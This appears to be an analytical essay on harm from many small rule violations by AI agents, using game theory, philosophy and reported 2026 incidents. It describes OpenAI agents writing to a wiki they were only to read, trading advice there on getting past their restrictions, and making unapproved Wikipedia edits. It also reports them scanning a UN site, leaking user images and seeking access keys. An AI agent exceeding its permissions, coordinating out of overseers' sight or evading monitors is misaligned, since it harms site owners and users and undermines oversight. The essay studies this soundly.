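# Enforcement and collective action when many AI agents each commit small violations

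## What is the problem with many small violations?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as browsing, buying, posting or running code, with little step-by-step instruction. One agent breaking a rule may do almost no harm, but the harm can become large when a great many agents break the same rule. Enforcement usually starts from a culprit and a victim, so it handles this kind of harm badly. Economists and lawyers know the problem from overfished lakes and petty tax evasion, and AI agents make such violations easier to commit.

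*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that it calls very low-stakes. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later where to eat and cancel the rest. One such user takes one table from each restaurant for a few hours. But suppose each restaurant has 40 tables. Forty users with such assistants then hold every table in town, however many restaurants the town has, and the next person who wants dinner finds nothing free. The forty users eat at one table each and cancel their other reservations, many of them too late for the restaurants to fill the tables.

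People already do this by hand. El Español's *Fernando, el hostelero que 'pilla' a los que hacen 4 reservas* (2026) reports that Madrid restaurateur Fernando Moya found more than 20 tables in one weekend whose holders had also booked elsewhere, some at as many as four restaurants. Four is probably about as many bookings as a person will bother to make, but an AI assistant has no reason to stop there. Free booking without a deposit relies on the effort that extra bookings take. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that many institutions rely on such friction, meaning the time, money or labour that large-scale action normally takes, and that AI removes much of it.

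The diner in the example is the deployer, the person or firm that runs an agent for its own purposes. The developer is the company that trained the agent's model, and a single model can run in millions of agents at once. A violation is a single act in which an agent breaks a law, a contract, a site's terms or a stated instruction. Holding ten tables probably breaks no law, but it is a violation if the restaurant forbids it. The restaurant Misipasta, for example, told its booking platform, Resy, that it no longer lets one guest hold several reservations within a set period. Aggregate harm is the total harm from all violations of one kind, whoever committed them.

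An agent can commit a violation that its deployer didn't want. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), a study of agents that buy goods under environmental rules, found that compliance depended on the agent's whole surroundings, including managers' preferences, signals from peers and urgent deadlines. The deployer may also not know about the violation. ynet's *מתווכחים על ארוחה שאף אחד מהם לא טעם* describes an investor whose agent sent Resy about 200 requests an hour for one Manhattan steakhouse. He didn't learn that Resy had blocked his account until he tried to book a different meal.

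### The social dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which selfish incentives diverge from the collective good. Invented numbers show how it works. Take 100 diners who share a town's restaurants. Holding spare tables is worth $5 to the diner who does it, for the freedom to decide late. It costs the restaurants $10 in empty seats, which they recover through higher prices, so that each of the 100 diners pays 10 cents. One diner's gain or loss is then:

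| | No one else holds spare tables | All 99 others hold spare tables |
|---|---|---|
| **This diner books one table** | $0 | −$9.90 |
| **This diner holds spare tables** | +$4.90 | −$5.00 |

Whatever the others do, holding spare tables leaves this diner $4.90 better off. If all 100 diners therefore hold spare tables, each ends up $5 worse off than if none did. Game theorists call a choice that benefits the individual at the group's expense "defection."

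More generally, let *b* be the private gain from one act, *c* the total harm it does, and *n* the number of people who share that harm equally. Defection pays when *b* is greater than *c/n*, and it makes the group poorer when *c* is greater than *b*. The dilemma covers everything in between:

*c/n* < *b* < *c*

As the group grows, the lower bound shrinks towards zero. A diner among 100 bears 10 cents of the harm from his own act, while a diner among a million bears a thousandth of a cent. Friction matters because *b* is the gain minus the effort of getting it. If ringing ten restaurants takes more than $5 worth of a diner's time, *b* is negative and he books one table. An assistant that makes the calls for free turns *b* positive for every diner at once, even if no one has become greedier.

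The same situation also fits the model of a public-goods game, in which players contribute to a benefit they all share. The benefit here is a booking system that asks for no deposit and accurately shows which tables are free. Diners contribute by holding only the table they mean to use. Someone who holds ten tables is free-riding, which means enjoying the shared benefit without contributing to it. If enough people free-ride, everyone loses the benefit. Misipasta now charges every guest, honest or not, a $2.50 booking fee to keep bots out.

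### Why ordinary enforcement fails

Investigating one violation can easily cost more than the harm it did. SchedulingKit, a site that collects scheduling statistics, cites an OpenTable estimate from September 2026 that a no-show at a table for two costs a restaurant $80. A table cancelled well in advance costs less, perhaps nothing. To act against one booking, somebody has to establish that an agent made it, who deployed the agent, which rule it broke, and that the guest did not just fall ill. An hour or two of skilled work on those questions can cost $80 before anyone has collected a penalty.

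The loss to each victim is also small. Resos, which sells booking software, counted 87,953 no-shows in a year at 2,417 restaurants, or about three a month per restaurant. At $80 apiece, that is roughly $2,900 a year for one restaurant and $7 million for all of them. The count includes every kind of no-show, most of them presumably by people who booked for themselves, so it indicates the scale of the harm but not the share that agents cause.

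Even the total is uncertain. A study by the booking platform TheFork, cited by El Español, estimates that no-shows and multiple bookings cost restaurants between 5% and 20% of their turnover. Bloom Intelligence's *Restaurant No-Shows in 2026*, which draws on more than 641,000 reservations, found that 3.7% ended in a no-show and another 15% in a cancellation. It attributes higher figures elsewhere to surveys of owners that combine the two. Booking records are better evidence than owner surveys, though both firms sell to restaurants and have some interest in the problem looking serious.

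Detecting violations is not enough to stop them. Moya's software, CoverManager, warns him when a guest has booked at other restaurants on the same platform, but he honours the bookings anyway. Colleagues who began to charge for reservations told him that their bookings fell, and with an average bill of €20 to €30 he cannot afford that. Punishing double-booking is itself a social dilemma, because only the restaurant that does it loses customers, while every restaurant in town gains from better-behaved diners. Enforcement is therefore a public good, and each victim has reason to leave it to the others.

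AI makes complaints easier to write, and small losses evidently no longer keep everyone quiet. ynet quotes a senior manager at a large New York restaurant group who guesses that chatbots wrote about half of the complaint letters she now receives, some of them about a wait for a table. This only partly helps, because somebody has to read the letters, and a complaint that took no effort to write is weak evidence that anything happened. In the experiments in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), badly behaved agents filed false reports to eliminate competitors, which made the reporting system useless.

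Many small violations also make it hard to assign responsibility for the harm. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish poor record-keeping from what they call diffuse causation, where no step was decisive because the harm emerged from many individually reasonable acts. Better logs fix only the record-keeping. A perfect record of the town's bookings would show forty near-identical acts, and removing any one would have freed one table per restaurant and left the rest of the shortage in place. Legal systems usually look for a single responsible person, but the record would not help an enforcer name one.

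### Independent choices, correlated behaviour and coordination

The same total can come about in different ways, and a remedy that works for one may be useless for another.

In the simplest case, many deployers choose independently, as when thousands of diners each tell their assistants to hold a few spare tables. Reid and colleagues describe a digital equivalent in which agents draw freely on a shared daily pool of credits for a paid online service. The pool runs out before it resets, which stalls even the agents that used it modestly. The remedy is to change what each deployer stands to gain, through a price, a quota or a penalty. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint does not last, because agents that hold back lose out to those that do not.

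Many agents can behave the same way without anyone choosing it. Suppose a popular model has picked up a habit in training of holding several restaurant tables whenever its user seems undecided. Every copy then does it, though no diner asked for it and few would notice. Fining the diners one by one would be slow and rather unfair, whereas the developer could correct all the copies with one change to the model. A careless update could introduce the habit just as quickly. Sometimes the harm comes only from agents acting at the same time. Reid and colleagues imagine shopping agents that all detect the same small price cut by an energy retailer, switch to it together, drive its price up, and move on together to the next. Each switch is sensible and lawful, so there is nothing to punish, and they propose compulsory delays and automatic pauses as remedies.

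Using different models helps less than one might expect. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both got a question wrong.

Agents coordinate when they exchange information and act on a joint plan. Booking agents, for example, might tell one another which tables they hold, then trade them. The obvious target for enforcement is the channel they use to communicate. In the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to *Norms at a Price* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents coordinated through an improvised message board that nobody monitored. However, it is not always clear whether agents are coordinating. Reid and colleagues report that margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms (older software, not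 language models). The algorithms had no explicit means of communicating, but they could react to one another's prices, and no one can close that channel without hiding prices from customers.

These patterns can look identical from the outside. A booking platform that sees a surge of requests when tables are released cannot tell from the surge alone whether the diners, the model or an arrangement between agents produced it. It may not be able to infer the number of deployers from the number of agents either. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, according to Reid and colleagues. Some apparent crowds of small violators will turn out to be one large violator with many accounts. Ordinary enforcement works well enough against a single large violator, provided that someone can link the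 accounts.

### Pervasive monitoring and its costs

If acts are too small to investigate one at a time, the obvious answer is pervasive monitoring, which means recording and inspecting every act of every agent. Two other methods cost far less. A restaurant can count its empty tables, which gives it a total without needing to know what any agent did. A platform can keep logs but inspect only a chosen sample of them, which is an audit.

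Loss of privacy is the most immediate harm, because a full record of what an agent does is close to a full record of its user's life. The Insider's *Британские рестораны возвращаются к бронированию по телефону из-за ИИ-агентов* reports that Meta's assistant Muse can, with permission, read its user's email, shop and book tables. It also cites a Reuters finding that Muse had gained access to users' encrypted Signal chats without their knowledge. A complete log of such an agent would contain messages from friends and colleagues who never deployed an agent or agreed to be recorded. CoverManager's warnings are much less intrusive, but they still reveal to one restaurant that a guest has made plans elsewhere.

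Most of the money goes to inspection, because reading a log costs much more than storing it. The investor's agent in New York sent about 200 requests an hour. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each request would need 33 minutes to check an hour of its work, and a million such agents would keep more than half a million reviewers busy around the clock. Reid and colleagues add that reviewers under such a load come to trust what they see and approve it by reflex, so the spending would produce less scrutiny than it appeared to. Automated reviewers cost less, but they are often language models themselves and may share the blind spots of the agents they check.

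Incomplete monitoring also invites evasion. *Norms at a Price* argues that if agents comply only where they expect detection, compliance across a system will be limited by its least monitored part. On that view, a monitor that covers 95% of activity may push violations into the other 5% instead of preventing them. The argument is theoretical and depends on how much agents actually change their behaviour when watched, but it gives anyone who monitors them a reason to keep extending coverage.

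Monitoring every agent would concentrate power. No one can currently do it. Reid and colleagues point out that each organisation's logs stay within that organisation, and that on the open internet no central party can issue identities to all agents or order them to shut down. A body that monitored every agent would need the authority to require each one to carry an identity and to combine the records of rival firms. It would see those firms' prices and suppliers, as well as the private errands of millions of people. And since almost every deployer would have some small violation on file, it could choose whom to pursue.

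## Where are deployed agents already doing this?

Most of the measured cases date from 2026 and concern one developer, OpenAI. They came to light after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, which prompted the company and outsiders to look for similar incidents. In these cases OpenAI seems to have both developed and deployed the agents, often for research. That makes them simpler than the case of forty diners with forty assistants, because one company could in principle have stopped all the agents.

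### Crawlers and the load on Wikimedia

A crawler is a program that goes through a website page by page and copies what it finds. A site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to leave certain pages alone, but the file can't force them to comply. Wikimedia, the foundation that hosts Wikipedia, told an internet-engineering group that some crawlers ignore robots.txt, some get around the foundation's rate limits, which cap how fast one visitor may request pages, and some disguise who they are.

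According to the foundation's slides, large companies also do not always know what their own crawlers are doing, and several teams in one company may download the same data separately. Each team decides independently and pays almost none of the server costs, so it has little reason to ask whether a colleague already has a copy. Wikimedia says that bots collecting training data have burdened its sites since early 2024, according to Engadget's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity*.

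Agents add to this traffic. On 5 October 2026 Wikimedia announced that agents it believes OpenAI operated had sent millions of requests to its public interfaces and crawled millions of pages. The announcement, quoted in Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026), also gives Wikipedia's ordinary traffic as up to 15 billion page views a month. Even ten million requests would be less than 0.1% of that, so the agents hardly changed the overall load.

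The trouble was in one small part of the system, the Wikidata Query Service, which lets people search the database of facts behind Wikipedia. The agents sent it hundreds of thousands of queries. A query makes a server search for an answer, which usually takes far more work than sending out a stored page. In May the service partly failed. Half of outside queries timed out and six servers gave out data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), which cites Wikimedia's incident report. The failure harmed the researchers, librarians and developers who use the service, and Wikimedia's donors pay for the servers and staff time.

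Wikimedia says the agents' queries "may have contributed" to the outage, and OpenAI has not verified this, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*. Such uncertainty is typical when many small actions may together cause a harm. Wikimedia can count the queries it attributes to OpenAI, but to show that they caused the outage, it would have to know whether the service would have failed without them. It has not published an estimate of what the damage cost, though it says it is already paying for the extra activity.

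This case fits correlated behaviour best. Wikimedia looked for signs that the agents had used its systems to coordinate and found none. Some agents kept notes about their tasks on a public note-taking tool that Wikimedia hosts, but the notes did not seem to lead to any joint action. It is not clear whether the traffic has ended or, if it has, why.

### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. It had received about 20 edits in the decade before OpenAI's agents found it, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. The agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May 2026 and first succeeded on 24 May, according to tbreak, another technology site. Researchers counted roughly 18,000 posts by agents, most of them on DseWiki and the rest on other open sites. Another published figure, 15,000, is Reuters' minimum for DseWiki alone.

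The agents were working on timed tasks that required them to look things up on the web. They were supposed to read websites without writing on them. Instead, they "asked for answers, pooled results" and exchanged advice on getting past their restrictions, according to the researchers' report, quoted by Clark in *Import AI 472*. This was coordination, but it may not have started that way, since the agents began to address one another only in June. Before that, many copies of one model may simply have had the same task and found the same page.

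One more post on a disused wiki does almost no harm. The combined harm fell mainly on a moderator, who began deleting the pages in June. Checking 15,000 edits at ten seconds each would take about 42 hours, while checking all the edits from the previous decade would have taken about three minutes. OpenAI also lost out, because it learns little about how well an agent can search when the agent copies its answers.

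The moderator's deletions did not stop the agents, which set up backup pages. Their activity collapsed a day after OpenAI learned of it, and the researchers think OpenAI stepped in. The timing is the only public evidence for that, but such a collapse is what one would expect if one company controlled all the agents.

Stopping the agents account by account would have been hard. They posted under more than 3,700 names, averaging about five posts per name, and a limit strict enough to catch that would also catch an enthusiastic human newcomer. The network addresses were much more revealing. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, so the 3,700 names probably belonged to one operator.

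The case became public only in September. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about the case for weeks without disclosing it. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had used wikis as message boards (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

### United Nations scans and user images

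Between 13 April and 19 June 2026, agents made more than 16,000 scans of UNCTADstat, a United Nations site for trade and development statistics. TechRadar's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* attributes the count to an independent researcher, Rowan Howard-Jones, who considers it "highly likely" that OpenAI operated the agents. OpenAI says it is reviewing the findings and has offered the UN a briefing, but it has not confirmed that it operated the agents. Other accounts put the count at more than 16,500.

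The 16,500 scans over 68 days come to only about ten an hour. The steakhouse agent in New York would have reached that total in three and a half days. The data was public, and nobody has reported that the site slowed down. The scans are worrying because the agents kept guessing at ways in after plain requests had failed. The count stops on 19 June, and the reason is not public. Correlated behaviour would explain agents that all respond to a refusal by trying again, but some coordination is possible, because Howard-Jones also found a connection to another wiki that people had previously linked with OpenAI's agents.

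The user-image case involved few acts, but each could cause serious harm. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found 53 instances "to date" in which agents had posted images supplied by ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites, according to a company post quoted in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026). The links were unlisted, so a stranger would have needed the address to find an image. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet*, the agents were part of OpenAI's research environment and had access to the images because OpenAI trains and tests its models on some consumer data after removing names and other identifying details.

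OpenAI would not say whether the images showed real people, so outsiders cannot judge how much harm each upload did. The hosting sites have removed most of the images at OpenAI's request. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents agreed on the uploads, which again points to correlated behaviour.

### The work of reviewers and maintainers

Sites that accept contributions from strangers depend on reviewers, who are often unpaid, to check them. Machine-written bug reports and code contributions burden these reviewers much as chatbot-written complaints burden restaurants, because someone has to read each one before rejecting it.

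Wikipedia tries to keep that work manageable by requiring operators to disclose their bots and get community approval before the bots edit. The OpenAI agents that edited Wikimedia's wikis had no approval. Almost all their edits were tests in sandboxes, practice areas that ordinary readers do not see, so the direct damage was slight. But a few edits changed the settings of a citation tool in ways that Wikimedia considers potentially malicious, and reviewers could not have identified those without checking every edit.

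RubyGems is a registry from which programmers download packages of code in the Ruby language. In May 2026 it paused new sign-ups because of an attack involving hundreds of packages, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The pause also blocked honest programmers who wanted to join, much as Misipasta's booking fee charges every guest because of the bots. Independent researchers later attributed the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents, and OpenAI says it is investigating.

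It is harder to say which pattern RubyGems fits. The researchers point to package names containing "oai" and to code that looks machine-written. Those clues suggest a common origin, but they would appear whether the agents were following a plan or just acting alike. The agents also tried to collect keys that give programs access to other services. Stealing even a single key can do serious harm, so only the flood of packages is clearly a case of many small violations.

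### Binding rules and mere requests

Some of these acts broke a rule that bound whoever ran the agent. Others only went against a site owner's wishes.

| Act | What stood against it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling pages listed in robots.txt | The site's request | Request only, unless a law or the site's terms also forbid it |
| Getting round a rate limit | A technical limit set by the site | Binding if the site's terms include the limit |
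| Editing Wikimedia's wikis with an unapproved bot | The community's bot policy | Binding on anyone who edits |
| Posting on the German wiki | The agents' own task, which allowed reading only | Broke the developer's restriction; disputed whether it was also hacking |
| Scanning the UN site | No clear prohibition, since the data was public | Not treated as a hack |
| Uploading users' images | OpenAI's standards for handling user data | Inappropriate by OpenAI's own account; legal status unsettled |

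The German wiki is the least clear-cut of these cases. Anyone could edit the site, so a person who posted there would normally have broken no rules. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, nevertheless calls the activity a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputes based on its own analysis. The agents clearly wrote where OpenAI had meant them only to read. That counts as a violation even if it wouldn't matter in court, but only OpenAI could enforce the restriction its agents had ignored.

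Sites rely on requests partly because binding rules are hard to use against small harms. According to Dickinson Wright, US computer-crime law lets a private victim sue only after a loss of at least $5,000. The 16,500 UN scans would reach that sum on server costs alone only if each scan cost about 30 cents, and answering one request for public statistics probably costs a tiny fraction of a cent.

### What the record leaves out

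Outsiders identified several of these agents from the names and labels they used. About half of the usernames on the German wiki seemed to refer to OpenAI, including "OpenAIResearcher". The UN scans carried labels such as "CHATGPTTEST1", and the RubyGems packages had "oai" in their names. An agent that used an ordinary name, or none, would have been much harder to find. Wikimedia's investigation also focused on OpenAI's agents from the start, so it could reveal little about other developers' agents. OpenAI's prominence in the record is therefore poor evidence that its agents behave worse than others.

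The count is incomplete even for OpenAI. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers had identified at least 12 more sites within days of the first report on the German wiki. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes the people who keep finding such sites as volunteers. OpenAI had identified roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September, and the number has risen since. Its review of internal logs could take months.

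Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces OpenAI's statement on the wikis, in which the company said it had historically treated misalignment (behaviour that departs from what a model's makers intend) largely as a research question. It described models' general tendencies in research publications but had not defined when it would report a particular incident. It has since introduced a framework for doing so and notified dozens of outside organisations.

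Victims cannot complain about violations they do not know about. OpenAI says it cannot notify the people whose images its agents uploaded, because it removed the information linking each image to its owner. That anonymisation protected the users, but it also kept them from finding out and complaining. Wikimedia knew something was wrong and has staff to investigate, but it still complained that attributing the activity was difficult and took effort. A small site with one moderator has little chance of attributing such activity.

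Public databases make the problem look even smaller. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded only 30 incidents since 2022, including deleted databases and intrusions, according to the news site ITWeb. A database of this kind would count the German wiki incident once, although it involved about 18,000 separate acts. Florida's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that AI developers were looking into tens of thousands of instances of their products bypassing guardrails and similar behavior. That figure may count single acts, while the database counts whole episodes, so the two cannot be compared. Neither figure gives a rate, because nobody has published how many acts the agents performed without breaking any rule.

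Evidence is scarcest for ordinary deployers. OpenAI could search its own logs for its own agents, but no one holds equivalent logs for a million customers who each run an assistant. When one of those assistants reserves tables at ten restaurants under its user's real name, each restaurant sees a single normal booking.

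## When does one violation matter if harm has a threshold?

The example of the diners assumed that each spare table costs the restaurants $10, but harm often grows less evenly. A web server may respond promptly to every request until it is nearly full, then respond to almost none. In such cases, a few violations do nearly all the damage, most do none, and it is hard to tell which are which.

### How harm grows with the number of violations

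Harm grows in proportion to the number of violations when each one does the same damage regardless of the others. The uploads of ChatGPT users' images roughly fit this pattern because the fifty-third exposed its owner as much as the first. A moderator who checks every edit also loses time in proportion to the number of edits, at least until he has no time left to check more.

Harm accelerates when each violation does more damage than the one before. Queues are the standard example. If requests reach a server at random and take varying amounts of time to process, the average time to an answer is 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals), with both measured per second. A server that can handle 100 requests a second takes 0.02 seconds on average when 50 arrive, 0.1 seconds when 90 arrive and a full second when 99 arrive. One more request per second adds 0.0004 seconds to the average time when 50 are already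 arriving, and half a second when 98 are.

When harm accelerates with load, unpredictable load increases the expected harm. At a steady 74 requests a second, this server responds in about 0.04 seconds. If the load is 50 half the time and 98 the other half, the average load is still 74, but the average of the two waits is 0.26 seconds. Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) likewise argue that if climate damage accelerates with warming, greater uncertainty about warming means greater expected damage. Agents that share a model are likely to produce such swings in load.

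A threshold is the number of violations above which a shared resource or service fails. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) describes a village that lives off a small lake. The fish replace themselves as long as each villager keeps to a fixed catch. One extra fish makes no difference, but if several dozen people each take one extra, the stock collapses. The shared daily pool of credits that Reid and colleagues describe works the same way, since nobody notices heavy use until the pool is empty.

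Few real services have a perfectly sharp threshold. The Wikidata Query Service, for example, failed only partly in May. A threshold simplifies a very steep curve, but it makes the incentives much easier to calculate.

### The threshold game

Suppose that 1,001 agents use a free database, and each can evade the database's rate limit. Evading it gives the agent's deployer faster answers worth $1. The database keeps working with up to 500 violators but fails if there are more, which costs every deployer $10. In general, there are *N* agents, and each gains *g* by violating and loses *L* if more than *T* agents violate.

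A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would do better by changing only its own. In one equilibrium of this game, exactly 500 agents violate. A violator that stopped would give up $1 and change nothing else. An agent that isn't violating could gain $1 by starting, but as the 501st violator it would lose $10 because the database would fail. This equilibrium exists whenever *L* is greater than *g*.

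In the other stable outcome, all 1,001 agents violate. Each deployer ends up $9 worse off than if none had, but an agent that stopped on its own would cost its deployer another $10, because the remaining 1,000 would still bring the database down. No other number of violators is stable. Below 500, another agent could violate without bringing the database down. At 501, any violator would rather stop and save the database. From 502 to 1,000, the database fails anyway, so the remaining agents would do better to violate too.

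Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, analysed this structure as a public good that exists only if enough people contribute. Here the good is a working database, and deployers contribute by not committing the violation. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that it is always an equilibrium for the efficient number of people to contribute. In the proportional case, Bolle and Spiller note, the only equilibrium is that no one contributes. With a threshold, the 1,001 deployers could gain $500 in total instead of losing $9,009.

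The difficulty is deciding which 500 agents may violate. Agents that cannot communicate, and have no way to tell themselves apart, cannot divide into 500 violators and 501 others. The most they can do is each violate with the same probability *p*, which is called a mixed equilibrium if no agent would do better by choosing differently. An agent will randomise only if both choices are worth the same to it, so its gain must equal its expected loss:

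*g* = *L* × P(pivotal)

An act is pivotal if it moves the total across the threshold by itself. That happens when exactly *T* of the other *N* − 1 agents violate, so if they choose independently,

P(pivotal) = [(*N* − 1)! ÷ (*T*! (*N* − 1 − *T*)!)] × *p*ᵀ × (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻¹⁻ᵀ

*Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) shows that this probability has a single peak. In terms of violations, it peaks at *p* = *T* ÷ (*N* − 1), where the expected number of other violators is *T*. For the database, the peak is at *p* = 0.5, where the probability is about 0.025. A mixed equilibrium therefore requires a loss at least 40 times the gain. For the database's users, the loss is only ten times the gain, so agents that all follow the same rule will all violate.

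If a failure cost each deployer $100, there would be two mixed equilibria. In one, each agent violates with a probability of about 48% and the database fails about 9% of the time. In the other, those figures are about 52% and 91%. Only the first is stable. If the violation rate drifts a little above 48%, each violation becomes more likely to be the one that causes the failure, so agents do better by holding back and the rate falls again. Above 52%, failure is so likely that holding back rarely prevents it, so the rate climbs until everyone violates and the database always fails.

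Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that mixed equilibria "disappear" as the number of players grows. With a million other agents and a threshold of half a million, the probability that one agent's violation is decisive peaks at about 0.0008, so the loss from crossing the threshold would have to be some 1,250 times the gain from violating to deter that agent. In an example from Nöldeke and Peña, six people must contribute, and contributing costs a fifth of the benefit. The chance of success falls with each person added to the group, and nobody contributes once the group exceeds 22.

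### Why a sharp threshold can help

A threshold can also make each contribution matter. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, consider neighbours who want a streetlight. Each offers any sum he likes, and a collector buys the light if the offers cover its cost and returns the money if they do not. When the offers add up to exactly the cost, anyone who reduces his own loses the light, so nobody gains by free-riding.

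This game also has equilibria in which the light is never built, because everyone offers so little that no one person would want to fill the gap. Bagnoli and Lipman rule these out by assuming that each neighbour allows for small mistakes by the others, and that nobody offers more than the light is worth to him, even by mistake. Suppose the light costs 1 and two neighbours each value it at 0.6. Neither will offer more than 0.6, so an offer below 0.4 cannot get the light built, and each does better to offer more. In every remaining equilibrium, neighbours who together value the light at more than its cost get it.

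The result depends on conditions that agents rarely meet. Bagnoli and Lipman assume that everyone knows how much everyone else values the public good. They also assume that contributions are refunded if the total falls short of the threshold, but restraint is hard to refund. An agent that ran slowly all morning can't recover the lost time if the database fails at noon. A promise to slow down only if enough others promise too would be closer to their game.

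The good must also come in large steps. Bagnoli and Lipman imagine two neighbours who each value a first streetlight at 1 and a second at 0.7, where one light costs 1 and two cost 2.3. Both lights are worth buying. But if the neighbours pay for both, at least one of them pays 1 or more, and he can cut his offer by 1 and lose only the second light, which is worth 0.7 to him. As the steps get smaller, ordinary free-riding returns. Engineers usually prefer a service that slows down gradually to one that crashes. This is kinder to users, but the smaller steps give each of them less reason to hold back.

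### The chance of being pivotal

How much one violation matters depends heavily on what the agent committing it knows about the others. Suppose that each of the 1,000 other agents independently commits a violation with probability 0.5. The expected number of violators is 500, and the chance of exactly 500 is about 0.025. The total lies between 450 and 550 more than 99% of the time, and the chance of exactly 600 is about 5 in 100 billion. Raising the database's capacity from 500 to 600 therefore makes a single violation about half a billion times less likely to be pivotal.

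Now suppose that the agents all have the same probability of violating, but nobody knows what it is, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Every total from 0 to 1,000 violations is then equally likely, so the chance of being pivotal is 1 in 1,001 wherever the threshold lies.

A failure costs the 1,001 deployers $10,010 between them. Multiplying that by the chance of causing it gives the expected harm of one act:

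| What the agent knows | Chance of being pivotal | Expected harm to all deployers | Expected harm to its own deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others violate with probability 0.5; threshold is 500 | 0.025 | About $252 | About 25 cents |
| Others violate with probability 0.5; threshold is 600 | 5 in 100 billion | Less than a ten-thousandth of a cent | Effectively zero |
| Others' probability is unknown; any threshold | 1 in 1,001 | $10 | 1 cent |

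A deployer who cares only about himself violates in all three cases, since even 25 cents is less than the $1 he gains. One who counts the harm to everyone should comply in the first and third cases but could justifiably violate in the second.

### Kagan and Budolfson

Philosophers disagree about which row describes ordinary life. The debate concerns consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their results. If one extra fish makes no difference, a consequentialist seems unable to object to taking it, even though the village starves if everyone takes one.

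Kagan replies that the fisherman has misdescribed his act, which will very likely make no difference but has a small chance of destroying the whole stock. In Kagan's example, a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. Out of every 25 customers, 24 have no effect on the next order, and one causes 25 more birds to be raised and slaughtered. A customer who does not know his place in the sequence has a 1 in 25 chance of being that one, so the expected harm of each purchase is that of raising and slaughtering one chicken. In general, if *n* acts together do more harm than good, each has a 1 in *n* chance of causing all the harm, so each does more harm than good in expectation.

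Kagan does not rely on the idea that each person is responsible for an equal share of the result. Using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, he points out that if five people save 25 lives when four could have saved them all, each person's equal share is five lives. The fifth person could then claim to have done more good by staying than he would have done by leaving to save one person elsewhere, even though his presence saved nobody.

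In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) disputes the figure of 1 in *n*. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If Richard sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. That larger run adds 5,000 shirts, so a purchase would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering it to cause one extra shirt on average. The real chance is far smaller, because sales have never come within 2,000 of the trigger. Budolfson argues that real supply chains contain similar buffers, such as meat that passes its date on a supermarket shelf. The buffers need not be large, he says, as long as they are reliable.

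Both are right about some cases. Kagan's customer knows nothing about where he stands in the sequence (the third row of the table), while Budolfson's knows a good deal (the second row). They disagree about how much people usually know about the distance between the likely total and the threshold, and settling that requires looking at the particular system. Operators of computer services deliberately keep spare capacity, so Budolfson's account fits most requests to Wikipedia's ordinary pages. It is less convincing for the query service, where the agents' requests may have helped to cause the outage.

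It also assumes that past totals are a good guide to future ones. A decade of edits to the German wiki would have been no guide to what happened once agents found it. The tiny probability in the second row holds only if agents choose independently at a known rate. If the common rate could be anything between 0.4 and 0.7, the chance that exactly 600 others violate rises from 5 in 100 billion to about 1 in 300, and the expected harm of one act rises to about $33. Agents that share a model can easily change their behaviour together, so this kind of uncertainty about their violation rate is probably normal.

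*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) responds to Budolfson differently, arguing that the best reasons to think one person's restraint is pointless are usually also reasons to think the whole group's restraint is pointless. If 500 agents normally violate and the database can handle 600, even all 500 stopping would prevent no failure, because the database wasn't going to fail. This argument is weaker when the total is far above the threshold. If all 1,001 agents violate and the database can handle 500, no agent can prevent the failure alone, but 501 could prevent it by stopping together.

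Some harms may have no trigger. Kagan adapts another of Parfit's examples, in which a thousand people each control a switch on a torture machine. Each switch raises the current too little for the victim to feel any change, but together they cause agony. The 1-in-*n* argument does not cover this case, because possibly no single switch makes the victim feel worse. Overloaded computers usually do have a trigger. Most programs stop waiting for a response after a fixed time, so a delay too short for anyone to notice can still push a request past the limit and make it fail.

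### Uncertain thresholds

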